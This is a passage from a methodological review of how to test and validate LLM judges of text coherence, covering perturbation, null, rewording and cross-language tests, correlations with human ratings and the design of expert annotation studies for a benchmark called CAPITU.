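Milder damage would be more useful for a benchmark like CAPITU, whose leading models probably differ in small ways. Its researchers could move one sentence in every answer, then two, then three, and record the average score each time. Those averages would give a scale for judging the gaps between models. If moving one sentence lowers the score by ten points, GPT-5's lead of 1.4 points over GPT-5.2 with reasoning is trivial. If moving three sentences lowers it by only 1.4 points, the lead could reflect a substantial difference, but the judge isn't sensitive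 enough to detect smaller ones. If scores hardly fall however many sentences are moved, the judge's scores can't support any claim about the order of ideas in these texts.

That last conclusion follows only if the edits make the text less coherent. The order of a list of separate facts may not matter, so a judge would be right to ignore shuffling there. This is a risk with SummEval's bullet-point reference summaries. Inserting a sentence from an unrelated document is safer, because it almost never fits. The edits should also resemble the faults that models make. Current models seldom produce shuffled sentences, but they do pad, repeat themselves and drift from the question, and a judge that catches shuffling might still miss those faults.

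### Scoring identical texts

In a null test, the researcher gives the judge two identical texts, so any difference between the scores must come from the judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to pairwise comparisons. The paper calls a judge's preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the small current that light sensors produce even in complete darkness.

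Two Qwen models compared 102 pairs of identical answers under neutral instructions and again under stricter ones. Neither model ever preferred one copy to the other. This makes a true preference rate above about 3 percent unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

The same models then compared each answer with one that the source benchmark had labeled as worse. Under neutral instructions, the older model, Qwen2.5-32B, picked the better answer in 168 of 204 comparisons and declared one tie. Under the stricter instructions, it picked the better answer only 120 times and declared 67 ties. Its perfect result on identical answers hadn't revealed this loss, because even a judge that always answers "tie" would pass the null test.

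A model can also fail the null test and still be useful. Under neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 pairs, narrowly missing the researchers' standard for the test. But it picked the better of two different answers 89 percent of the time, which made it far more useful than Qwen2.5-32B with strict instructions.

Identical texts may also fail to reveal a position bias. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical answers. Usami and colleagues then gave it 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements, showing each pair in both orders. For 58 of those pairs, it chose the answer in the same position both times.

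For pointwise scoring, a null test means scoring two copies of a text separately. The steering study did this by accident with its pairs of identical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely scored the copies differently, but it gave nearly everything 100, so the matching scores are only weak evidence of consistent judgment.

Another null test measures how large a gap can arise when there is no difference between systems. The comparison of two human samples in the CHORD study is one example. The CAPITU team could run another without new judgments by splitting one model's 200 coherence scores into two random halves, comparing their averages, and repeating this a thousand times. Gaps between halves should be about 1.4 times as large as chance gaps between two full sets of 200 separate answers. If the halves often differed by two points or more, chance alone could account for GPT-5's 1.4-point lead.

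### Repeating and rewording the request

If rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning changes its score, the score depends partly on the wording. *JudgeSense* measures how often this happens. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote five short prompts for coherence, all asking for a score from 1 to 5. Each of 25 judges scored 250 SummEval summaries, using two of the five prompts for each summary and scoring it twice with each prompt.

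The repeats matter because a judge may disagree with itself even when nothing changes. The cost of rewording is therefore a difference:

Cost = agreement with the same wording − agreement with different wording

Here agreement is the share of summaries that get exactly the same score both times. Results for five of the judges show how much they varied:

| Judge | Same wording | Different wording | Cost of rewording |
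|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.978 | 0.892 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | 0.062 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.002 |

Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all its scores when the prompt stayed the same, but changed a third of them when the wording changed. Repeating the original prompt alone would have made it look perfectly stable. DeepSeek V4 Flash, in the last row, changed 37 percent of its scores even without rewording, which is the only reason rewording seems to have no effect on it.

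For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude judges whose agreement with the same wording is below 0.90. Among the remaining 19, agreement falls by an average of 0.181, or about 18 summaries in every 100. Across all 25 judges, the average drop is 0.158. The drop is much larger for coherence than for the study's other three tasks, where it averages 0.057 for judging whether a statement is true, 0.045 for choosing the better of two answers and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant passage.

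Much of the difference comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent answers than a binary choice does. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is still the largest of the four, but not by much. Most changes on the full scale were by a single point.

More stable scores don't make a two-level scale better. If a judge moves from a firm 5 to a hesitant 4, the two-level scale records no change, even though the judge's assessment has changed just as much. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that the small losses on their two-option tasks may partly reflect such hidden changes.

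Model size didn't predict stability, but the way researchers ran a model did affect it. The team retested Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that lets a model work through tasks. The harness sent the summaries in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. The judge's agreement with itself on the same wording fell from 0.998 to 0.684, while the measured effect of rewording fell from 0.206 to 0.124. The second figure makes the judge look less sensitive to wording in the harness, even though its scores were much noisier there. A stability test therefore has to use the set-up that will produce the published scores. Caching should also be off, as Norman and colleagues recommend, because a stored response would make any judge look perfectly repeatable.

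The figures from *JudgeSense* don't apply directly to every coherence study. None of its coherence prompts defines coherence or describes the middle scores, so judges with a fuller rubric might be more stable. None of its 25 judges is an OpenAI model, so it offers no estimate for GPT-4o-mini in CAPITU. It also measures changes in single scores, which may cancel out in a system's average. Even if a wording lowers the averages, the ranking stays the same when every system's average falls by the same amount. Researchers can test this by scoring the whole set of texts under several wordings and checking whether the order of the systems changes. For CAPITU, each extra wording would take 3,600 judgments.

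A stable judge can still be inaccurate, and *JudgeSense* reports accuracy separately. Its accuracy test is strict because a judge must match the rounded expert score exactly. The best judge did so only ten percentage points more often than a constant answer of 4 did, and with 250 summaries, the margin of error on its result is about six points either way. Only six of the 25 judges matched the experts at least 40 percent of the time.

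The paper also reports weighted kappas for coherence, which give credit for near misses. They range from 0.579 to 0.941 for the 16 judges with stable enough results on all four tasks. Each kappa compares a judge's scores under one wording with the same judge's scores under another. The paper mentions them beside its accuracy figures and suggests that judges may agree with the experts on the ordering even when they miss the exact score. That may be true, but these kappas are no evidence for it because they don't use the experts' scores.

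### Changing the language

The texts in these perturbation and rewording tests were in English, and a judge that works in English may not work in Portuguese. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, looked for this problem by having six models write customer-support dialogues in three related languages, Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and in English for comparison. The settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem, came from the same lists in every language. GPT-5-mini then judged 100 dialogues per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal reasoned that a judge that worked equally well in every language should rank the six models in roughly the same order each time.

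For grammar, readability and fluency, the rankings in the three related languages matched well, with Kendall correlations of at least 0.70. For coherence, the study reports correlations of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. Chung and Freienthal conclude that judging coherence doesn't transfer reliably between these languages.

Their published coherence averages, on a scale with a maximum of 3, point the other way:

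| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 | 2.91 |

In the first three columns, the order changes only between the top two models and between the bottom two. Kendall correlations calculated from these averages are between 0.80 and 0.87, well above zero. An appendix to the paper also describes the coherence rankings for Finnish and Hungarian as stable, contradicting the main text. Unless the reported correlations were calculated from something other than these averages, the study gives little evidence that coherence rankings are unstable across the three languages.

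The English column is more informative. All six averages lie within 0.09 of each other at the top of the scale, while the Estonian ones span 0.65. Llama 3.1 8B gets 2.34 in Estonian and 2.91 in English, where it scores just above Mixtral. The judge can give lower scores, since it did so in Estonian. Small models probably do write much more coherent English than Estonian, but scores this high don't show how much of the narrower spread comes from the models being more alike in English and how much from the judge missing differences between them.

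Even a real change of order wouldn't prove that the judge had failed, because a model can be better at one language than another. The researchers tried to rule out other causes, with mixed success. Translating the judge's instructions into Estonian changed the scores by less than 0.05, so the language of the instructions probably doesn't matter in that case. They also compared six judges on Finnish dialogues and found similar results, but the judges in that test had to recover settings such as the industry, not rate coherence.

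A perturbation test in the target language compares each text with an altered version of itself, which avoids the problem of models with uneven language skills. Researchers can shuffle sentences without knowing the language. If GPT-4o-mini's scores fell as much for shuffled Portuguese essays as for shuffled English ones, that would be better evidence for CAPITU than any correlation between rankings.

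### How consistency can rise as information falls

Repeating, rewording and null tests all reward a judge for not changing its score. The easiest way to achieve that is to give nearly every text the same one. Suppose half of a set of texts are good and half are weak, and a judge gives each text either a 4 or a 5. The table compares three invented versions of this judge, assuming that chance affects each run separately:

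| Judge | Good texts given a 5 | Weak texts given a 5 | Gap between averages | Agreement with itself | Kappa with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Lenient | 98% | 90% | 0.08 | 89% | 0.03 |
| Always gives 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | undefined |

As the judge becomes more lenient, its agreement with itself rises from 68 to 100 percent, while the gap between its scores for good and weak texts shrinks to zero. Cohen's kappa falls because chance agreement is very high when nearly every score is a 5.

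*JudgeSense* guards against this by checking how widely each judge spreads its scores. Every judge used at least four of the five possible scores for coherence. But SummEval's old summaries vary a lot in quality. The same judges might give mostly 5s to the polished texts of current models, and so look much more stable.

A judge can be consistent and wrong even without a ceiling effect. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges they tested for consistency, with a reliability of 0.992. It was also one of the two judges with a strong position bias, and on a benchmark of questions with objectively correct answers, its kappa with the right answers was 0.289, the third lowest of all 21 judges in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar reliability of 0.977 but a kappa of 0.841. Knowing that a judge's reliability is about 0.98 is therefore very little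 help in predicting how often it is right.

Some reliability statistics describe the texts more than the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined several that come from the theory of school and psychological tests. One is KR-20, which measures whether the items on a checklist tend to agree about which answers are good:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / σ²)

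Here K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that satisfy item j, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not use the correct verdicts.

Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and got 4.72 percent of the verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting an item that the answer didn't contain. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Because a perfect judge would have received almost the same mediocre score, KR-20 can't be used here to measure the judge's accuracy.

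In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. It also depended on the pattern of errors. The judge's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which raised KR-20 to 0.522 from the 0.470 it would have averaged if they had been scattered at random. Zhu raises a similar objection to a reliability figure from item response theory, a family of models that estimate text quality and the judge's behaviour together.

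The same thing could happen in a coherence study that asks a judge to tick which of ten statements are true of each text, such as "the paragraphs are in a sensible order". If a polished style led the judge to tick most of them, the ten verdicts would agree and the coefficient would rise. Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way if they share a fault.

Kappa also depends on the texts. If they are all about equally coherent, even an excellent judge with a little random noise will have a kappa with itself close to zero. Adding damaged copies ensures that the set contains some real differences in coherence. If kappa stays near zero on the mixed set, the similarity of the texts no longer explains it.

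Damaged texts are also needed because a program could pass the other tests without measuring coherence. One that only counted words would be perfectly repeatable, ignore the wording of the instructions, score identical texts identically and work in any language. But it would fail a test in which the sentences were shuffled, because the word count wouldn't change. Passing this test as well shows that a model responds to the order of ideas. Edited texts can't show how many points a text should lose for a misplaced paragraph, compared with a repeated one or a missing link, because that depends on how much each problem troubles readers.

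## How closely do LLM coherence scores match human ratings where both exist?

Coherence scores from capable LLM judges correlate with expert ratings at about 0.5 to 0.6 on English news summaries, and at about half that on some other kinds of text. Much of the research on LLM judges tests qualities other than coherence, and some studies that collected coherence ratings report exact figures only for an average over several qualities.

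### Eleven judges on 20 datasets

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024). They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human annotations for more than 70,000 items, and had 11 language models annotate the same items. They used the original annotator instructions as prompts where these were available.

Three of the sources include coherence ratings. SummEval has its expert scores. NewsRoom has 420 summaries of news articles, each rated by three non-experts. ROSCOE has 756 step-by-step answers that GPT-3 gave to questions from four older datasets. For coherence alone, the results appear only in a chart, where two Mixtral models did best, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The exact figures are Spearman correlations averaged over four qualities for NewsRoom and SummEval and two for ROSCOE, with coherence among them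 each time:

| Judge | NewsRoom | SummEval | ROSCOE, maths problems | ROSCOE, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Command R+ | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

GPT-4o's correlations for the four NewsRoom qualities hardly differ (a standard deviation of 0.02), so its correlation for coherence must be close to 0.59. To estimate how well a person would do, Bavaresco and colleagues correlated single raters with the average of all three and got 0.62. That estimate is inflated because each rater's own score makes up a third of the average. Even three people scoring at random would reach about 0.58, or 1/√3. GPT-4o's scores were not part of the average, so 0.59 is a good result. But the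 three raters barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11), so their average is an unreliable standard.

The high figures for maths problems probably reflect correctness as well as coherence. A solution with a wrong step can look both incorrect and incoherent, and a judge that can do the arithmetic will catch the error. Every judge did much worse on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

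JUDGE-BENCH also covers whether a reply plausibly continues a conversation, which is closely related to coherence. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.66 for telephone conversations and 0.69 for written dialogues, clearly below the human estimates of 0.80 and 0.79. The raters agreed with each other much more here, with alphas of 0.57 and 0.59.

On graded scales, all 11 models matched non-experts better than experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, as language models might, but they call this speculation. Experts and non-experts also mostly rated different datasets, so the gap may come from the texts rather than the raters. GPT-4o matched human ratings better on NewsRoom, which non-experts rated, than on SummEval, but Mixtral-8x22B did the reverse. If the raters do explain the gap, an LLM judge will look better when checked against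 non-experts than against experts.

The models also agreed with human raters more on human-written text than on machine-written text. These were different datasets too, so the same caution applies, but the result is still relevant because coherence judges mostly score machine-written text.

### What item response theory adds

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges. Each text takes the place of a student. Four versions of one prompt take the place of exam questions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. A program then estimates a hidden quality θ for each text that best explains the scores it got from the judge. The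 model is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or higher, so a lenient judge has low thresholds, and α is the judge's sensitivity to quality. Suppose β₄ is 0.5 and two texts have qualities of 0 and 1. If α is 4, their chances of scoring at least 4 are 12 and 88 percent. If α is 1, the chances are 38 and 62 percent, so the judge often gives both texts the same score or ranks them in the wrong order.

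Choi and colleagues require an LLM judge to pass two tests before they compare it with people. First, small edits to the prompt must have little effect on how the judge groups texts of similar quality (a coefficient of variation of at most 0.10). Second, at least 70 percent of the variation in the quality estimates must reflect differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

Choi and colleagues compare LLM judges with people by discrimination breadth, which is the median estimated quality of the texts that got a rater's highest score minus the median for those that got its lowest. They don't compare α because its value depends on how many of the available scores a judge uses. They divide the judge's breadth by the human breadth, so a ratio of 1 means that the judge's top and bottom scores lie as far apart in quality as people's do. They call a judge with a ratio above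 1 insensitive, presumably because it takes a larger difference in quality to move its score from the bottom to the top.

The table gives this ratio and the Pearson correlation with human coherence ratings of the same texts:

| Judge | SummEval: ratio | SummEval: correlation | HelpSteer-2: ratio | HelpSteer-2: correlation | TopicalChat: ratio | TopicalChat: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
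| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 1.79 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 0.57 | 1.29 | 0.39 | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.66 | 0.52 | 1.34 | 0.35 | 2.01 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.53 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 1.93 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.55 | 0.58 | 1.48 | 0.30 | 1.97 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 1.88 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.30 | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 1.97 | 0.21 |

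HelpSteer-2 consists of chatbot answers, and the criterion in its prompt is whether each one is "logically consistent and well-structured". In TopicalChat, coherence means that a reply is a valid continuation of the conversation.

Several of these results favour the judges. All 21 correlations are positive and statistically significant. On HelpSteer-2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are close to human calibration, with ratios of 1.03 and 1.10. Llama 4 Maverick is also close on SummEval, where every judge's median quality estimate rises steadily with the human score. Choi and colleagues infer that judges and people rate the same quality on different scales, which a simple rescaling might partly fix. When similar models judged images, the estimates often levelled off or fell as the human scores rose.

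The HelpSteer-2 result is weaker than it looks, however, because all seven judges failed the 70 percent test for coherence on that dataset, with values from 40 to 68 percent. This makes their ratios uninterpretable under the study's own rules. Of the 21 judge-dataset pairs, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on SummEval passed both tests. GPT-4o-mini, which is also CAPITU's judge, had the highest ratio of the seven judges on SummEval.

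A ratio near 1 also doesn't mean the judge and the raters agree about which texts are coherent. The program puts the judge's and the raters' quality estimates on separate standard scales, so the ratio depends largely on how rarely each uses its extreme scores. A judge that scored texts purely by length could match the human ratio. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has the ratio closest to 1 on SummEval but the lowest correlation. The study's other measure of alignment, the distance between the two distributions of estimated quality, has the same weakness. It is smallest for HelpSteer-2 (0.15 to 0.29) and largest for TopicalChat (0.43 to 0.55).

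The ratio can also hide a ceiling effect. Suppose people use all five scores equally often, while a judge gives 70 percent of texts a 5 and 1 percent a 1. If estimated quality follows a bell curve in both cases, the judge's breadth is 2.96 and the human breadth is 2.56. The ratio is 1.16, which is close to 1, even though the judge's scores don't distinguish among the top 70 percent of texts.

The correlations are therefore the better guide, though even they may understate the judges' ability. The SummEval prompt printed in the paper asks for scores from 1 to 3, then from 1 to 5, and covers four qualities at once. Still, the SummEval figures are consistent with the Spearman correlation of 0.56 that GPT-4 reached in *G-EVAL*.

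### Newer judges and stories

Each test of a newer judge covers a narrow kind of coherence. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), language models filled gaps in stories and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results. People rated a random sample of 300. The raters agreed with each other on coherence with a Cohen's kappa of 0.717, and the judge's Spearman correlations with them were 0.593 and 0.549. A kappa and a correlation aren't directly comparable, though the paper describes the gap between these figures as small. The correlations are about as high as the best ones on SummEval.

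*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. GPT-5 and 36 people rated how coherently advertisements fitted into chatbot answers. The researchers correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. GPT-5's correlation with the group was higher than that of 29 of the 36 people, and it predicted the group's average about as well as two randomly chosen people would. This is the best result for any judge here, though whether an advertisement fits an answer is a much narrower question than whether an essay is coherent.

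Matching human ratings seems to be harder for stories. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) had three LLM judges and three human annotators rate 200 retold stories. Two of the four criteria, logic and completeness, are close to coherence. Gemini 3 Flash's Spearman correlation with the annotators' median score was 0.34 for logic, 0.52 for completeness, and 0.44 on average over all four criteria. Selene, a small open model built for evaluation, reached only −0.05 for logic. The paper treats Gemini 3 Flash as comparable to a human annotator, because an average annotator's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40. But this comparison favors Gemini, because its scores were compared with the median of three people, which is steadier than the median of two. The alternative annotator test avoids this problem by leaving out one annotator at a time and comparing both that person and the model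 with the remaining annotators.

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested models on stories with known faults instead of comparing their scores with human ratings. The models rated coherent and incoherent stories on a seven-point scale. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated coherent stories 1.66 points higher on average, and only large models did better than chance. Signals inside the models distinguished the stories better than their ratings did, so the models detected faults that their ratings barely reflected.

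*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that LLM ratings correlate highly with human ratings when they rank story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately for single stories. If these findings about general story quality also hold for coherence, an LLM could be good enough to rank systems that differ clearly, but its score for any one text could still be unreliable.

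### Essays and other languages

A 2023 study by Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein examined GPT-4 and the coherence of student writing. Bavaresco and colleagues cite it as one of the studies that found LLM judgments correlated well with human ones. The larger essay comparisons described earlier used overall grades, not coherence ratings.

There is little evidence on coherence outside English. Choi and colleagues used only English text, and JUDGE-BENCH includes other languages only for translation. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, lists one study in which lawyers and a language model scored legal headnotes, the short summaries printed above court decisions. The Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.26 overall but only 0.07 for clarity and coherence. The model did better on concrete details,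 such as which articles of law a headnote cited.

*Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) found closer agreement on qualities other than coherence. People and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated stories based on Persian proverbs, with agreement coefficients of 0.87 for relatedness to the proverb and 0.83 for overall quality. Agreement on fluency was lower, both among people and between people and Gemini. The paper attributes this to modern models rarely making grammatical errors, and coherence ratings of short texts may well have the same problem.

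None of these studies gives a figure for coherence in Portuguese. The comparison on Brazilian school-leaving essays comes closest in language, but it used exam marks.

### What a small audit can support

Some researchers check a coherence judge on a few dozen of their own texts. This takes little effort, but the result's usefulness depends on how many of the texts are incoherent.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, built a chatbot that explains the predictions of other AI systems, and had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether the chatbot's answers made coherent use of the earlier conversation. The judge agreed with a human annotator on more than 80 percent of answers in both domains, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it can be a useful proxy. But the annotator had rated 90.9 percent of the answers coherent in one domain and 94.7 percent in the other, so a program that always replied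 "coherent" would have agreed with the annotator at those rates. The percentages also imply about half a dozen incoherent answers at most, which is too few to show whether the judge can recognise one.

A 50-item audit in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because nearly half its texts were incoherent. The researchers disabled selected attention heads, components that move information between words, and collected questions that the model then got wrong. Qwen3-235B sorted the failures into loss of coherence, failure to retrieve information, and other. One author labelled 50 of them without seeing Qwen's labels, and the labels matched on 39 (78 percent, kappa 0.633).

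Agreement on whether an answer was incoherent is more relevant here than agreement on every type of failure. The published table of labels shows that the judge and the annotator agreed on this for 43 of the 50 answers, a kappa of about 0.72. The judge flagged 18 of the 23 answers that the annotator considered incoherent, and two that the annotator did not.

With 50 items, the true rate of agreement on all three labels could plausibly be from 65 to 87 percent. The rubric defines loss of coherence as gibberish, broken sentences and endless repetition, and the judge also had a correct answer for comparison. The audit therefore supports using this judge to screen out severely incoherent text, but not to make finer distinctions. Because the second opinion came from one of the authors, we also don't know how often two independent readers would have agreed.

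Correlations from small samples are even less certain. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 rated 54 conversations for consistency, which is related to coherence, and for collaborativeness. Their ratings had correlations of 0.18 to 0.31 with human ratings. With 54 texts, a measured correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.5, and a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from 0.27 to 0.68. With 300 texts, the range around 0.5 narrows to 0.41 to 0.58.

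### How far a result carries

The study by Choi and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of how agreement with human ratings varies by type of text. The same seven judges had correlations of 0.48 to 0.58 on summaries, 0.24 to 0.39 on chatbot answers and 0.21 to 0.30 on conversational replies. The definition of coherence changed along with the texts, so we can't tell from the study which mattered more. Researchers who move to a new kind of text usually change the definition too.

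Changing the prompt can affect how closely an LLM's scores match human ratings, even when the texts and the judge stay the same. GPT-4o scored SummEval summaries in both large studies. In JUDGE-BENCH, its correlation with human ratings averaged 0.35 over the four qualities and varied so little between them that the correlation for coherence can't have been much above 0.45. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the correlation for coherence was 0.57. The studies used different correlation statistics and possibly different versions of GPT-4o, which may explain part of the gap.

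Results for one judge are also a weak guide to another. *Agenda-based Narrative Extraction* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 to score sequences of news articles. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.53 for coherence, compared with 0.88 for how well each sequence supported a given viewpoint. At least one judge must therefore differ considerably from human raters on coherence. Choosing a newer model doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on a different task, scoring legal reasoning, and found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human consensus.

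Agreement may depend on which model wrote the texts. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), where coherence was one of the criteria, the judge's correlation with human raters was 0.48 for text from Claude models and 0.18 for text from GPT models. The published p-values imply only about 27 texts in each group, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four with samples that small. This gap is a reason to sample texts from every system in a validation study, but it doesn't prove that the judge treats them differently.

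Finally, a correlation from varied texts overstates how well a judge will do on similar ones. If the judge's errors stay the same size while the spread of human ratings shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For CAPITU, the nearest published result is GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.52 with human ratings on SummEval, whose older systems ranged from poor to good. If expert ratings of CAPITU's answers were spread half as widely as SummEval's, the correlation would fall to 0.29. At a third of the spread, it would fall to 0.20. These estimates don't account for the changes from English to Portuguese, from summaries to literary commentary, and from a five-point scale to a 0-to-1 scale.

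## What would a validation study with expert annotators have to show?

Published correlations between model scores and human ratings vary so much with the judge, the prompt and the kind of text that a team can't rely on them for its own benchmark. It needs expert ratings of its own texts. The study should show that the judge's scores fall when expert ratings fall, that this holds for the kinds of answers in the benchmark, and that the judge doesn't overrate some systems relative to others. It must also be able to show that the judge is unreliable, so the sample needs answers that vary in coherence. If it contained only 50 fluent answers that all deserve a 5, a judge that gave every text a 5 would pass.

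### Finding and briefing the experts

SummEval shows that crowd workers who pass ordinary quality controls can still score summaries very differently from experts. Fabbri and colleagues accepted only workers from three English-speaking countries who had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97 percent. These workers agreed with each other about as well as the experts did at first, yet their scores were almost unrelated to the experts' scores. The workers' disagreements also looked much the same for all four qualities, perhaps because their overall impression of each summary influenced every score. Agreement among raters therefore doesn't prove that they are rating coherence.

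Raters need to be able to distinguish coherence from related qualities such as fluency, and a team can test this before hiring anyone. It could give candidates a well-written text in a scrambled order and a clumsy text in a sensible order. A suitable rater would mark down the scrambled text for coherence and the clumsy one for fluency. Editors and teachers who mark essays are good candidates, but a legal or medical text may need a specialist, because other readers might not notice a missing step.

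*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends at least three raters per text. With only two, a study can show whose ratings the LLM judge's scores resemble more, but it can't compare the judge with a wider group. Raters should work alone, without seeing the judge's score, each other's ratings or the name of the system that wrote the text. If they need to discuss the rubric, they can do so in a pilot round on other texts.

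*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, used a design worth copying. It selected 45 exam solutions, three for each of 15 tasks. For each task, one solution was written by a person without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded every solution blind, using the same rubric as the language model judge. Each task's writer also graded its solutions, but the agreement figures exclude these grades because the writer knew the intended answer. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the human grades. With a sample of 45, that is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.60 to 0.86.

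The experts need to use the same rubric as the LLM judge. If the experts get a page of definitions and the judge gets one line, low agreement may only show that they were rating different things. The experts and the judge should also see the same material. SummEval's raters saw summaries in groups of five, each including the reference summary as a common point of comparison. An LLM judge that reads one summary at a time has nothing to compare it with, so some of its disagreement with the SummEval experts may come from how the summaries were presented.

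### Choosing the texts

A random sample of the benchmark's answers shows how the judge performs on typical texts. But if 95 percent of the answers are good, a random sample of 100 will include only about five weak ones. The team should therefore add answers from weaker models and answers that the judge scored low. These can't replace the random sample, because answers with faults that the judge missed will be among those it scored high.

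The study should also include deliberately damaged texts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes a case where Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators on ordinary medical concepts (kappa of 0.78) but poorly on altered ones (0.24). A validation study with only ordinary concepts would have missed this weakness. Experts should rate the damaged copies too, since moving a sentence doesn't always make a text less coherent. They should see the original and its damaged copy in different sessions, so that they don't just spot the change.

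The results for each kind of text need separate reporting, because a mixed sample raises the correlation. Suppose a judge's score always equals the experts' rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Sample | Standard deviation of expert ratings | Correlation with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answers | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Typical and weak answers | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Typical, weak and damaged answers | 1.0 | 0.89 |

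The judge's errors are the same size in every row, so a team that tested only typical answers might reject a judge that can recognise bad writing. Reporting the average error size alongside the correlation helps prevent this.

### How disagreement among experts limits the correlation

Even a perfect judge can't match ratings that contain random error. If r is the average correlation between two raters and k is the number of raters whose scores the team averages, the reliability of that average is

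R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach is √R. This gives the following limits:

| Correlation between two raters | One rater | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

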